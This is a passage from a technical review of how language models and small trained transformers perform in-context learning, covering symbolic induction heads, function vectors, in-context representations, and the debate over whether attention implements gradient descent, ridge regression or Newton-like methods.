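This is unusually good evidence for an abstract variable, because transplanting the answer itself couldn't produce "sand". But the abstraction is incomplete, and the outputs of the first two kinds of head still contain some information about the particular words. Ablating the top-scoring heads of each kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, though the comparison was with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, which is a weaker test than a comparison with random heads.

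Most symbolic induction heads are not ordinary induction heads. Across all heads, the symbolic-induction score has a correlation of 0.13 with the prefix-matching score and 0.82 with Todd and colleagues' function-vector score. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. Some of the 0.82 correlation is expected because both scores measure how patching a head's output at the final position changes answers to ABA and ABB prompts. Still, the result suggests that a function vector might arise when these heads look up what filled the same place in earlier demonstrations and return its role.

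### A circuit that works before the model does

Models often fail at these patterns with one demonstration. In a 2026 study listed as both *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* and *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit*, Melissa Wessel tested whether the circuit is missing in those cases or receives too little input. She recorded the outputs of the three kinds of head in prompts with ten demonstrations and patched them into prompts with one or none.

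| Prompt | Unpatched accuracy | With ten-shot outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 1% | 56% |
| One demonstration, ABA | 17% | 88% |
| One demonstration, ABB | 57% | 93% |

A prompt with no demonstrations doesn't specify a rule, so 1% is expected. The rise to 56% could mean that the patch supplies the rule, which the rest of the model then applies, or that it supplies the answer, since retrieval heads write the answer token directly. Patching only the retrieval heads raised one-shot ABA accuracy to 67%. Wessel argues that injecting the answer should have given the ten-shot accuracy of 99%, so the shortfall implies that the model computes the rule. But patching selected heads could fall short for many other reasons.

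The symbolic induction heads provide a better argument. Their outputs also helped when the ten-shot prompt followed the same rule with entirely different tokens, so that it couldn't supply the right answer. Injecting function vectors into prompts without demonstrations raised accuracy to as much as 86%. These vectors largely replaced the induction stage, but they worked only if the retrieval stage was intact.

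Since the weights never change, the circuit must in some sense exist before the first demonstration. Its later stages already work when something supplies the rule. More demonstrations strengthen an initially weak signal, and the causal effect of individual heads grows up to eightfold between one demonstration and ten. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that transformers trained from scratch on a rule task also develop symbol abstraction heads. However, those models applied the rule to the query by rotating their internal state, so the later stages may vary between models and tasks.

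### A map of words built from context

Context can also change how a model represents words. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid, then took a random walk between neighbouring words and gave Llama-3.1-8B the resulting sequence. To continue it correctly, the model has to name a word next to the last one on the grid.

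For each word, Park and colleagues averaged the residual stream over its recent occurrences. When they plotted these averages along the two directions of greatest variation, the words gradually formed the grid. They measured this with the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average state for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Suppose apple, car, bird and water form a ring in that order. If their states are the corners of a unit square in the same order, the squared distances between neighbours add up to 4. If car and bird swap corners, two of the links become diagonals and the total is 6. The formula counts every link twice, so it gives 8 and 12. The energy fell as the walk got longer and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to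 rise quickly.

A model can keep its old associations between words alongside a new arrangement learned from context. When the prompt placed the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two main directions in the model's representations still followed calendar order, and the next two followed the scrambled order. With enough context, the model's answers followed the scrambled order.

Park and colleagues suggest that the model is implicitly searching for the arrangement with the lowest energy. A simpler process could also draw neighbours together. In a random walk, the word before "bird" is always one of its neighbours. A previous-token head that copies some of the preceding word into each position would therefore mix every word's average state with those of its neighbours. Ruling this out would require ablating such heads.

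It is also unclear how much the model relies on the map to answer. Park and colleagues compared its accuracy with that of two simple rules, which copy a neighbour as soon as the current word has appeared once or twice before, respectively. After 50 words on a 25-word grid, their formula gives an 87% chance that the current word has appeared before. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, unlike the curve for either rule. This rules out perfect copying, but not an induction head whose influence grows with repetition.

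In a more direct test, Park and colleagues shifted the last word's state along the main directions to another word's place on the map. When they used two directions, the model's top answer was a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time on the grid and 61% on a ring, compared with 16 to 20% for random shifts or no shift. However, the shift may also make the model treat the last word as the other word, in which case ordinary copying would give the same result. They describe the test as preliminary. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeated the task with an instruction between the walk and the answer, and found that models that form such maps have difficulty using them.

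### A shared space for concepts

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more extensive causal tests on a less artificial task. The demonstrations pair descriptions with words, and the model must then give the word for another description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Llama-3.1 70B scored 75% with one demonstration and 88% with 24.

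From about layer 40 of 80 onwards, the states at the final position varied mostly within a subspace that stayed similar from layer to layer. Xu and colleagues corrupted part of the prompt, then restored only the component of the state in this subspace. At the best layer, this recovered 91% of the lost log-probability when the demonstrations' descriptions were wrong, 88% when their labels were wrong, and 98% when the query was wrong. Random subspaces of the same size recovered much less.

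That comparison favours the chosen subspace. The researchers selected it because it contains most of the variation between queries, so patching it should nearly restore the answer. Removing the subspace is a more demanding test, and it had a moderate effect. The log-probability of the right word fell by a little over 1 at the most affected layers, reducing its probability to roughly a third. Other parts of the state must therefore carry some of the same information.

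The relations between concepts also transferred between prompts. Xu and colleagues took the difference between the states for two concepts under one set of demonstrations, rotated it to fit the subspace of another set, and added it to the state for one of the concepts there. This shifted the model strongly towards the other concept, almost as much as a difference taken from the same prompt did. They had fitted the rotation on separate concepts, so the effect couldn't have come from fitting it to this pair. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also find compact subspaces that carry task information in structured tasks, but they don't claim to have recovered a full circuit.

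### How the mechanisms compare

| Task | What the model matches | What reaches the query | Closest earlier mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding $k$ | No match with the query found; heads collect from all outputs | The constant $k$ | Function vector |
| Off-by-one sums | The final "=" with earlier answers | Parts of "+1" | Induction circuit that delivers a function vector |
| ABA and ABB | Tokens within a demonstration, then places across demonstrations | The role of the missing item | Function vector, built by induction over roles |
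| Word grid | Possibly the current word with its earlier occurrences | A place among neighbours | Unclear, perhaps token induction |
| Descriptions to words | Not traced to specific matches | The concept described | Neither, since the content changes with the query |

The first three circuits tell us the most about rules, and in each of them the demonstrations supply something more abstract than a token. They also suggest that induction describes how heads find the relevant place in the prompt, while a function vector describes what they retrieve. A head can do both, which may be why the off-by-one circuit resembles induction in how its heads are connected and function vectors in its output.

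Artificial prompts make these experiments possible because random words or an arbitrary constant keep the model from relying on remembered associations, and researchers can change the rule while leaving nearly everything else the same. But the fixed format may also make the problem easier to solve. In "lamp^river^lamp", an item's position alone defines its role, whereas roles in ordinary sentences have no fixed positions. The results from Qwen and from base 8 show that splitting numbers differently or adding one condition can change the mechanism or make it fail.

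Evidence from tasks with real-world content is still limited. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) studied prompts that map a product to the city where its maker is headquartered, which requires the model to infer an unstated intermediate step. A 27-billion-parameter model first represented the intermediate concept and then used it to produce the answer. The 2-billion-parameter version had a much weaker and noisier form of the same circuit, which became stronger with more demonstrations.

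## Gradient descent inside the forward pass: small trained transformers

To study how models infer a function from examples without the complications of language, researchers train small transformers from random weights on prompts that contain only numbers. Each prompt lists pairs $(x_1,y_1),(x_2,y_2),\dots$ and ends with a query $x$, whose output the model must predict. One linear function, $y=w\cdot x$, produces all the outputs in a prompt. Every prompt has a new random $w$, so the model can't store $w$ in its weights and has to work from the pairs.

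Garg and colleagues first used this set-up in 2022. Their trained models predicted new linear functions about as well as least squares, the standard method that picks the $w$ with the smallest total squared error on the examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that linear functions are useful here because the right answers are already known from statistics. With no noise and enough varied examples, least squares recovers $w$ exactly. But many procedures lead to the least-squares answer, so a good prediction doesn't show which one the transformer uses.

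### One attention layer as one gradient step

A head without a softmax can make the same prediction as one gradient step from zero, as the first section showed. The explicit weights that von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down also allow further steps. In their prompts, one token holds both $x_i$ and $y_i$, and the query token holds $x$ and a zero. The layer works as follows:

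1. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ keep the $x$ part of each token and discard the $y$ part, so the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i\cdot x_j$.
2. $W_V$ computes $w_0\cdot x_i-y_i$, which is the error that the starting weights $w_0$ make on example $i$.
3. The head adds up these errors, weighted by the scores, multiplies the sum by a step size $\eta$, and adds the result to the $y$ part of token $j$.

In symbols, the update is

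$$y_j\;\leftarrow\; y_j+\eta\sum_i (w_0\cdot x_i-y_i)(x_i\cdot x_j)\;=\;y_j-\Delta w\cdot x_j$$

where $\Delta w=-\eta\sum_i(w_0\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i$ is the change that one gradient step makes to $w$ on the loss $\tfrac12\sum_i(w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$. No token holds $\Delta w$ explicitly. The $y$ part of each example now holds whatever the step has left unexplained, so a second layer can take another step by treating these remainders as its targets.

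Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3, a step size of 0.1 and $w_0=0$. The function is doubling, so the right answer is 6. The gradient at zero is $-(2\cdot1+4\cdot2)=-10$. One step therefore moves $w$ to 1, which predicts 3.0. In the attention layer, the query's scores with the two examples are 3 and 6, the weighted sum of the outputs is $2\cdot3+4\cdot6=30$, and multiplying by 0.1 again gives 3.0. Further layers continue from there:

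| | $y$ part of example 1 ($x=1$) | $y$ part of example 2 ($x=2$) | $y$ part of the query ($x=3$) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3.0 |
| After two layers | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |
| After three layers | 0.25 | 0.5 | −5.25 | 5.25 |

The prediction appears with a minus sign, which the model's final readout removes. Each step multiplies the error by $1-0.1\,(1^2+2^2)=0.5$, halving the gap between the prediction and 6. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples instead of summing it, so the step size of 0.1 here is 0.2 in their formula.) The construction keeps the query token out of the keys and values because later layers would otherwise use its unfinished prediction as another example.

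### The solution that training finds

The construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To test whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples, whose inputs had ten dimensions with values between −1 and 1. They compared the trained layer with one step of gradient descent, using the step size that worked best over 10,000 tasks.

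The trained and constructed layers had the same average loss, made nearly the same predictions on new tasks, and responded almost identically to small changes in the query. Because different computations can give similar outputs, von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights. Only the products $W_K^\top W_Q$ and $W_OW_V$ affect the output of a linear layer, and after a simple rescaling the trained products closely matched the constructed ones. A layer with the average of the trained and constructed weights performed just as well as either. This is the best evidence in the paper, because averaging the weights of two networks that solve a task differently would usually produce a network that performs poorly.

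The trained layer also fails where gradient descent fails. Both got worse at the same rate when inputs covered a wider range than in training, and both diverged quickly when von Oswald and colleagues applied the same update repeatedly. When they scaled each update by 0.75, both reduced the loss steadily and equally over 50 repetitions, although the layer had been trained on only a single application.

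Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, independently constructed transformers that perform gradient descent, and found that trained models' predictions closely match those of gradient descent. Their construction is more complicated than that of von Oswald and colleagues, and needs several layers, including MLPs, for one step. Von Oswald and colleagues object that there is no evidence that training produces those weights. Their own evidence addresses this, but for a much simpler network.

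The format with $x_i$ and $y_i$ in one token is also unrealistic, since in ordinary prompts an input and its output occupy different positions. When von Oswald and colleagues put them in separate tokens, a two-layer model matched one gradient step, not two. Just before the model's performance jumped, the first layer's output at each token began to depend strongly on the neighbouring token. Presumably the first layer joins each input to its output and the second takes the gradient step. This resembles how a previous-token head and an induction head divide the work, and here too training worked only with a softmax in the first layer.

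Adding an MLP before the attention layer extends the account to curved functions. The MLP turns each input into features, and the attention layer then takes a gradient step on a linear function of those features. Gradient descent on a linear model can therefore handle curved functions, provided that training has already produced the right features. On sine waves with random heights and phases, a trained transformer of this kind closely matched a network whose features had been optimised for one gradient step on its last layer.

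### Why a single layer settles on one step

A single linear layer can't adjust its step size to the prompt, because the step size is part of its weights. With one-dimensional inputs, let $S=\sum_i x_i^2$. One step from zero leaves an error of $(1-\eta S)\,w\,x$ on the query, and the step size that minimises the average squared error is

$$\eta=\frac{\mathbb E[S]}{\mathbb E[S^2]}$$

For ten inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the learned step size is about 0.28, and one step removes 93% of the squared error on average. If the inputs instead range from −2 to 2, the same step overshoots, and the squared error is about 8.4 times that of always answering zero. The step size is fitted to the training distribution, which explains why the trained layer and the tuned gradient step both fail when the inputs range more widely.

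When inputs have several dimensions and some vary more than others, a single step size has to be a compromise. A layer can do better by storing a whole matrix $P$ in $W_K^\top W_Q$. Its first prediction then uses

$$w=P\sum_i y_i x_i$$

which is a preconditioned gradient step, one that moves further in some directions than in others. If a coordinate has small values throughout training, for example, $P$ can take a larger step along it.

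Mahankali and colleagues proved in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2024) that a single linear attention layer can't beat one gradient step on this kind of regression problem. Ahn and colleagues (2023) proved the corresponding result for preconditioned steps. These theorems explain why the layer that von Oswald and colleagues trained ended up so close to the one they constructed. They also make the finding less surprising, because training found the best solution available to a single linear layer, which can implement fewer algorithms than a deeper network.

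### Ridge regression and exact solutions

One of those options is ridge regression, which computes

$$w=\Big(\sum_i x_ix_i^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\sum_i y_ix_i$$

In ridge regression, $\lambda$ pulls $w$ towards zero, and setting $\lambda$ to zero gives least squares. If the outputs contain random noise, least squares fits some of the noise. When the true weights and the noise both follow bell curves, ridge regression with the right $\lambda$ has the lowest average error of any method. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai and colleagues, 2023) constructs transformers that approximate ridge regression to any desired accuracy.

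Akyürek and colleagues also constructed a transformer that performs ridge regression, and compared its predictions with those of trained models. The algorithm that best matched the trained models changed with depth and noise, and large models came close to the best possible predictor. A shallow transformer may therefore take a gradient step while a deeper one gets closer to the ridge solution, so the two findings don't conflict.

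These algorithms can be hard to tell apart from their outputs alone. In the worked example, ridge regression with $\lambda=5$ gives $w=10/(5+5)=1$ and predicts 3.0, the same as the single gradient step. If the prompt gains a third pair, (4, 8), the gradient step gives $w=0.1\times42=4.2$ and predicts 12.6, while ridge regression gives $w=42/(21+5)\approx1.62$ and predicts about 4.8. Comparing the algorithms by their outputs therefore requires varied prompts.

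Akyürek and colleagues also found that the models' late layers encode the estimated $w$ and sums such as $\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$, which are needed for the formula above. They call this evidence preliminary, and like Li and colleagues' classifier results, it doesn't show that the model uses the information.

Very simple regression problems may be solvable without repeated steps. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that computes the least-squares line for a single input variable using layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size. Calculating the line's slope requires dividing by the spread of the inputs, and the rescaling presumably does this. Some models trained with a penalty on large weights relied mainly on this method, though another, unidentified mechanism improved their fit. By contrast,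 adding layer normalisation in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments mostly made the models worse and less like gradient descent.

*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) separates the output of a trained linear-attention model into two contributions. One had almost exactly the slope of the least-squares line but was slightly too high or too low, and the other corrected the height. The combined output followed the line closely, so this division could not have been inferred from the final predictions alone.

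### Telling first-order from second-order methods

Gradient descent is a first-order method, meaning it uses only the slope of the loss. It is slow when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. Suppose that $\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ has strength 9 in one direction and 1 in another. The best single step size is 0.2, and each step leaves 80% of the error in both directions, overshooting in the steep one and falling short in the shallow one. The ratio of the largest strength to the smallest, here 9, is the condition number, and the number of steps required grows in proportion to it.

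Von Oswald and colleagues found that their multi-layer linear transformers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. A variant that they call GD++ matched the models well. Besides taking a gradient step, each layer changes the inputs themselves:

$$x_j\leftarrow\Big(I-\gamma\sum_i x_ix_i^\top\Big)x_j$$

This shrinks the inputs most in the steepest directions. With $\gamma=0.05$, the strengths of 1 and 9 become about 0.90 and 2.72. The condition number falls from 9 to about 3, so the best step leaves 50% of the error instead of 80%. In a model that applied one layer twice, von Oswald and colleagues could again average the trained and constructed weights without hurting performance. Averaging no longer worked in a five-layer model with separate weights, so the evidence for GD++ there is that its outputs are similar to the model's.

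Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that standard transformers learn something closer to a second-order method, which also uses the curvature of the loss. Their candidate is iterative Newton, a way of approximating the inverse of $S=\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ without dividing. It starts from a rough guess $M_0$ and repeats

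$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k,\qquad w_k=M_k\sum_i y_ix_i$$

In the example with pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), $S$ is 5. Starting from $M_0=0.1$ makes the first prediction the same as that of gradient descent:

| Estimate | Gradient descent | Remaining error | Iterative Newton | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Second | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Third | 5.25 | 0.75 | 5.625 | 0.375 |
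| Fourth | 5.625 | 0.375 | 5.977 | 0.023 |
| Fifth | 5.8125 | 0.1875 | 5.9999 | 0.0001 |

In this example, each step of gradient descent halves the error, while each step of iterative Newton squares the fraction of the error that remains, which goes from one half to one quarter to one sixteenth. On a graph with a logarithmic axis for the error, gradient descent gives a straight line and Newton gives a downward curve that gets steeper with each step. With many dimensions, the line for gradient descent flattens over time, because most of the remaining error is eventually in the directions where it shrinks most slowly.

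Fu and colleagues drew such a curve for a transformer by treating each layer as one step. They took a GPT-2-style model with ordinary softmax attention and trained a separate readout to get a prediction from each layer. When a prompt had more examples than dimensions, the error fell at an accelerating rate from layer 3 to layer 8, as it does with iterative Newton. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and some layers made as much as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The models also performed well at high condition numbers, which greatly slow gradient descent but hardly affect Newton.

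These curves are strong evidence against one plain gradient step per layer in this kind of model, but weaker evidence for iterative Newton specifically, because other fast methods could produce a similar curve. Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can perform one Newton iteration per layer, but the trained model progressed about three times as fast, so it can't be using that construction as it stands. They also didn't match its weights to a construction, as von Oswald and colleagues did for a single layer. More direct evidence would require finding an estimate of the inverse inside the model, changing it, and checking that the prediction changes as Newton's formula implies.

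The two accounts are also more similar than their names suggest. Von Oswald and colleagues note that the input change in GD++ resembles the first terms of a series for the inverse of $S$. After the first version of Fu and colleagues' paper appeared, Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) showed that a variant of gradient descent can imitate iterative Newton and converge at second-order speed. Whether to call such a procedure gradient descent is partly a matter of definition, but unlike the plain steps in the first construction, it corrects for curvature.

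### What the softmax adds

The linear constructions leave out the softmax that ordinary transformers use, and in von Oswald and colleagues' tests, a single softmax head couldn't match one gradient step. When a score $s_i$ is small, the softmax gives example $i$ a weight roughly proportional to $1+s_i$, so every example gets a constant share even if it is unrelated to the query. A second head can subtract this constant. Two heads came much closer to gradient descent but still fell short, and their trained weights showed this subtraction.

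Softmax attention may suit other tasks better. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) studied classification instead of regression. Each prompt has its own set of hidden class vectors, and each example is a point on a sphere that takes the label of the nearest class vector. A linear attention layer can again take one gradient step, this time on the loss used to train language models. This step gives the same dot-product vote among the labels as in the first section.

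A softmax layer takes a gradient step on a different model, which measures similarity with the radial basis function kernel, $e^{-\lVert x_i-x\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$. If all the vectors have length 1, this kernel equals a constant times $e^{x_i\cdot x/\sigma^2}$, which has the same form as an attention weight before normalisation. Near examples therefore count for far more relative to distant ones than they do in a linear layer. Suppose one example labelled A has a dot product of 0.9 with the query and three labelled B have 0.4 each. Summing the dot products gives 0.9 for A and 1.2 for B, so the linear layer favours B. With $\sigma^2=0.2$, the exponential weights sum to about 90 for A and 22 for B, so the softmax layer favours A.

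Normalisation then divides both votes by their total, which gives 0.80 and 0.20. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret this division as a learning rate that adapts to the context, which makes the step smaller when more examples are near the query. They report that trained linear and softmax layers each behave like the corresponding construction. The softmax layer did better on harder versions of the task, and further tests suggested that it needed both the kernel and the adaptive rate.

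For a single layer, however, the gradient-descent description adds little, because one gradient step from zero is the same calculation as a similarity-weighted vote. The two descriptions differ only when a model corrects its earlier errors over several layers, and Dragutinović and colleagues studied single-layer models.

### When the prompts change

Least squares does not depend on a training distribution, so if a transformer performs least squares, it should also work on linear functions unlike those it was trained on.

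The first difficulty is that trained transformers are imprecise. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues found that the average squared error of transformers stops falling at about $10^{-5}$, even when the examples fully determine the answer. Gradient descent on the same problems reaches an error nine orders of magnitude lower. The transformers also had trouble learning to multiply two lists of numbers element by element, an operation that any regression algorithm needs. But the plateau is only weak evidence against the algorithm itself, because a rough implementation of gradient descent would also be imprecise, and training puts little pressure on a model to remove an error that is already tiny.

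Changing the size of the outputs is a better test. Multiplying every $y_i$ in a prompt by ten also multiplies the prediction of gradient descent from zero by ten, so its relative error stays the same. How fast it converges depends only on the inputs. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) kept the inputs statistically similar and changed the distribution of the outputs. A 12-layer transformer was not robust to this change, although gradient descent was. This result is hard to explain as imprecision in an otherwise standard algorithm.

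*Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (Hill, Eyre and Creager, 2025) tested whether a transformer trained on inputs in some directions could do regression on inputs in others. Each prompt had 40 examples with 20-dimensional inputs, but during training all inputs lay in a random 10-dimensional subspace. The test inputs came from that subspace, from the 10 dimensions at right angles to it, or from the full space. Least squares works in all three cases, but the transformer predicted well only on inputs like those it had trained on, and even there its error levelled off orders of magnitude above that of least squares. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of whether language models can replace specialised ones, cites this work as the main evidence against the view that transformers run a known regression algorithm.

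The experiment rules out least squares and textbook gradient descent as complete descriptions of these models, but not a gradient step with learned parameters. If every training input has the form $(a,0)$, the weights on the second coordinate always multiply zero, so training never adjusts them. A layer could then take a perfect gradient step on every training prompt and still process an input of the form $(0,a)$ incorrectly. In a full transformer, this could happen as soon as the model reads the input, before any regression begins.

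Hill and colleagues avoided this problem in a second version, where the inputs covered all 20 dimensions and only the true weight vectors were confined to a subspace during training. The results were very similar. An inability to process the inputs therefore can't explain them, but a learned preconditioner still could. If $w$ never points in certain directions during training, the best matrix $P$ ignores those directions, and the model will fail on any task that needs them. In that case, the model has learned an update rule fitted to a family of tasks, which is much narrower than a regression algorithm.

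Hill and colleagues also found that the residual stream varied mainly along the same two directions for prompts like those in training. For unfamiliar prompts, the variation spread over many directions and changed from prompt to prompt. A clearer two-direction pattern was highly correlated with lower error. This could help predict failures, but the correlation doesn't show that the pattern produces the good predictions.

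Trained transformers do poorly on some unfamiliar tasks but well on others. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) trained a GPT-2 model on multiples of a single cosine curve and tested it on mixtures of three. The error rose as the mixtures moved away from the training curve. In another set-up, the error was negligible even on functions that had zero probability in training. The paper's proposed explanation is that those functions were combinations of ones that did occur. A learned matrix $P$ would behave the same way, because once training has covered two directions, the matrix also handles every mixture of them.

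The range of training tasks also seems to have a more abrupt effect. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Goddard and colleagues drew the training weight vectors from a cap on a high-dimensional sphere and varied the cap's angle. Below about 120°, the transformers did well only on tasks inside the cap, although caps of 45° or more allowed some success outside it. Above about 120°, they handled tasks from the whole sphere. According to Rezaee, noise in the outputs moved the threshold to roughly 135°.

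With short prompts, transformers trained on a small cap predicted tasks from that cap better than least squares did, because they could rule out most weight vectors before seeing any examples. The ideal predictor for the cap would use this knowledge fully but do very badly on tasks outside it. Goddard and colleagues found that the transformers did better than this ideal predictor on those outside tasks, which they attribute to the models' failure to fit the training distribution perfectly.

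## Gradient descent as an account of pretrained language models

The transformers in the previous section could do regression because researchers had trained them on regression prompts. Language models train on ordinary text, so they may have learned something quite different. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, objects that the paper by von Oswald and colleagues sounds like an explanation of models such as GPT but only studies small models trained on toy problems.

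*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers use "gradient descent" for two different things. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction for linear regression, the steps improve a small temporary model inside the transformer's activations. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the bolder claim that demonstrations affect a language model much as fine-tuning would, as if they had changed its weights. They tested this on pretrained GPT models and ordinary labelling tasks, and much of the later debate is about their claim.

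### Attention rewritten as a weight change

Take one attention head at the last token of a few-shot prompt. Let $q$ be its query vector, let the columns of $X$ represent the tokens of the query sentence, and let $x'_i$ represent the $i$-th token of the demonstrations. Without the softmax and the division by $\sqrt d$, the head collects

$$W_VX(W_KX)^\top q+\sum_i W_Vx'_i\,\big((W_Kx'_i)\cdot q\big)$$

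The first term doesn't involve the demonstrations directly. Dai and colleagues treat it as the head's zero-shot output and write it as $W_{\text{zs}}\,q$. Each part of the second term is a value vector multiplied by a dot product with $q$, which is the same as a matrix applied to $q$. The whole expression therefore becomes

$$\Big(W_{\text{zs}}+\sum_i (W_Vx'_i)(W_Kx'_i)^\top\Big)\,q=(W_{\text{zs}}+\Delta W)\,q$$

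The demonstrations now appear as a term added to a weight matrix. Gradient descent on a linear layer also adds a sum of this form, $\sum_i e_ix_i^\top$, where $x_i$ is a training input and $e_i$ is its error signal scaled by the learning rate. Dai and colleagues match the keys to the inputs and the values to the error signals, and call the values "meta-gradients".

The derivation assumes linear attention, but standard attention uses a softmax. This makes a head's output a weighted average of its zero-shot output, which comes from the query's tokens alone, and its output from the demonstrations. If the demonstrations receive 80% of the attention, the zero-shot output is scaled down to 20%, whereas linear attention keeps all of it and adds the demonstrations' contribution. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that standard attention may work in a more complex way.

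The match between values and errors is a bigger problem. In gradient descent, $e_i$ depends on how wrong the current prediction is, and it shrinks to zero as the prediction improves. The value $W_Vx'_i$ is whatever $W_V$ computes from the token. Von Oswald and colleagues chose a $W_V$ that computes the error, but the rewriting doesn't require this and works for any linear head with any weights. The case for implicit fine-tuning therefore depends on the experiments.

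### Comparing demonstrations with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues used GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on six datasets, four of which involve sentiment or subjectivity. They gave each model up to 32 demonstrations. They also fine-tuned a copy on the same examples, in the same order, with one step per example, and changed only the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. They then ran the fine-tuned copy without demonstrations and compared the two models in four ways:

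| Measure, averaged over six datasets | 1.3B | 2.7B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that demonstrations also make | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention within the query | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Agreement on which demonstration tokens matter | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random weights |

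The second and third rows are cosine similarities, and the last is a rank correlation. All four measures favour the hypothesis, but the first is weaker evidence than it appears. It takes the queries that the model gets wrong with no help but right after fine-tuning, and gives the share that it also gets right with demonstrations. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model scored 70.5% with no help, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with demonstrations. A method that answers nearly every query correctly will match most of fine-tuning's corrections, however it works. The measure also excludes queries that the model gets right with demonstrations but wrong after fine-tuning, which made up at least 18.8% of those reviews.

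Dai and colleagues also built a variant of attention modeled on momentum, a technique in which each gradient step includes a decaying average of earlier steps. Their variant adds a decaying average of earlier value vectors to the attention head's output. In models with 350 million parameters, this raised average few-shot accuracy from 51.9% to 54.7%. They take the gain as support for their account, but note that the change also gives recent tokens more weight, which is known to help language models anyway.

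### Untrained models score about as well

Deutch and colleagues re-examined the similarity scores and found a flaw in how Dai and colleagues compared attention outputs. The original measure rescales each output to length 1 before it subtracts the zero-shot output. Suppose that the zero-shot output $z$ has length 1, and that demonstrations and fine-tuning add vectors $r$ and $r'$ of length $\sqrt3$, at right angles to $z$ and to each other. The two changes have nothing in common, so their similarity should be 0. But $z+r$ and $z+r'$ both have length 2, and after rescaling the measured changes are

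$$\frac{z+r}{2}-z=\frac{r-z}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{z+r'}{2}-z=\frac{r'-z}{2}$$

Both now contain $-z$, so their cosine similarity is 1/4, higher than either average Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues left out the rescaling, the average for the 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The measure of attention within the query had a different weakness. It compared the attention scores themselves, so two models that had both barely changed from the same starting point would look very similar. Deutch and colleagues instead compared how the scores had changed.

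They then ran the same tests on models that can't learn in context. One had entirely random weights. Another kept the trained embeddings and normalisation layers but had random weights everywhere else. These are the averages over the five datasets they report for this comparison:

| Corrected measure | Trained model | Trained embeddings only | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in attention output | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
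| Change in attention within the query | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Training makes no difference on the first measure, so a score of this size can't be evidence of a learning procedure that the model acquired in pretraining. Some similarity presumably arises just because demonstrations and fine-tuning feed the same text through the same architecture. Deutch and colleagues' second measure doesn't really support their conclusion that untrained models do at least as well as trained ones. The trained model scored clearly higher than the fully untrained one on two of the five datasets and about the same or slightly lower on two others, so there may be a small but real effect on this measure.

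### Information from later layers

Deutch and colleagues also raise an objection that doesn't depend on any measure. In fine-tuning, the change to a layer, such as layer 3, depends on the layers above it as well as those below, because the error at the end of the network is passed back through them. That information isn't available to layer 3 when the model reads a prompt in a single forward pass, because the layer's output for each token depends only on the layers below it and is computed before the later layers run.

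To see whether this matters, they designed a version of fine-tuning that respects the order of the layers. It converts each layer's attention output directly into a prediction of the next token, as the logit lens does, and updates the layer using only the error of that prediction. Averaged over six datasets, this raised the similarity of changes in attention output from 0.102 to 0.167 and of changes in attention from 0.267 to 0.336. The exception was news classification, where both similarities fell.

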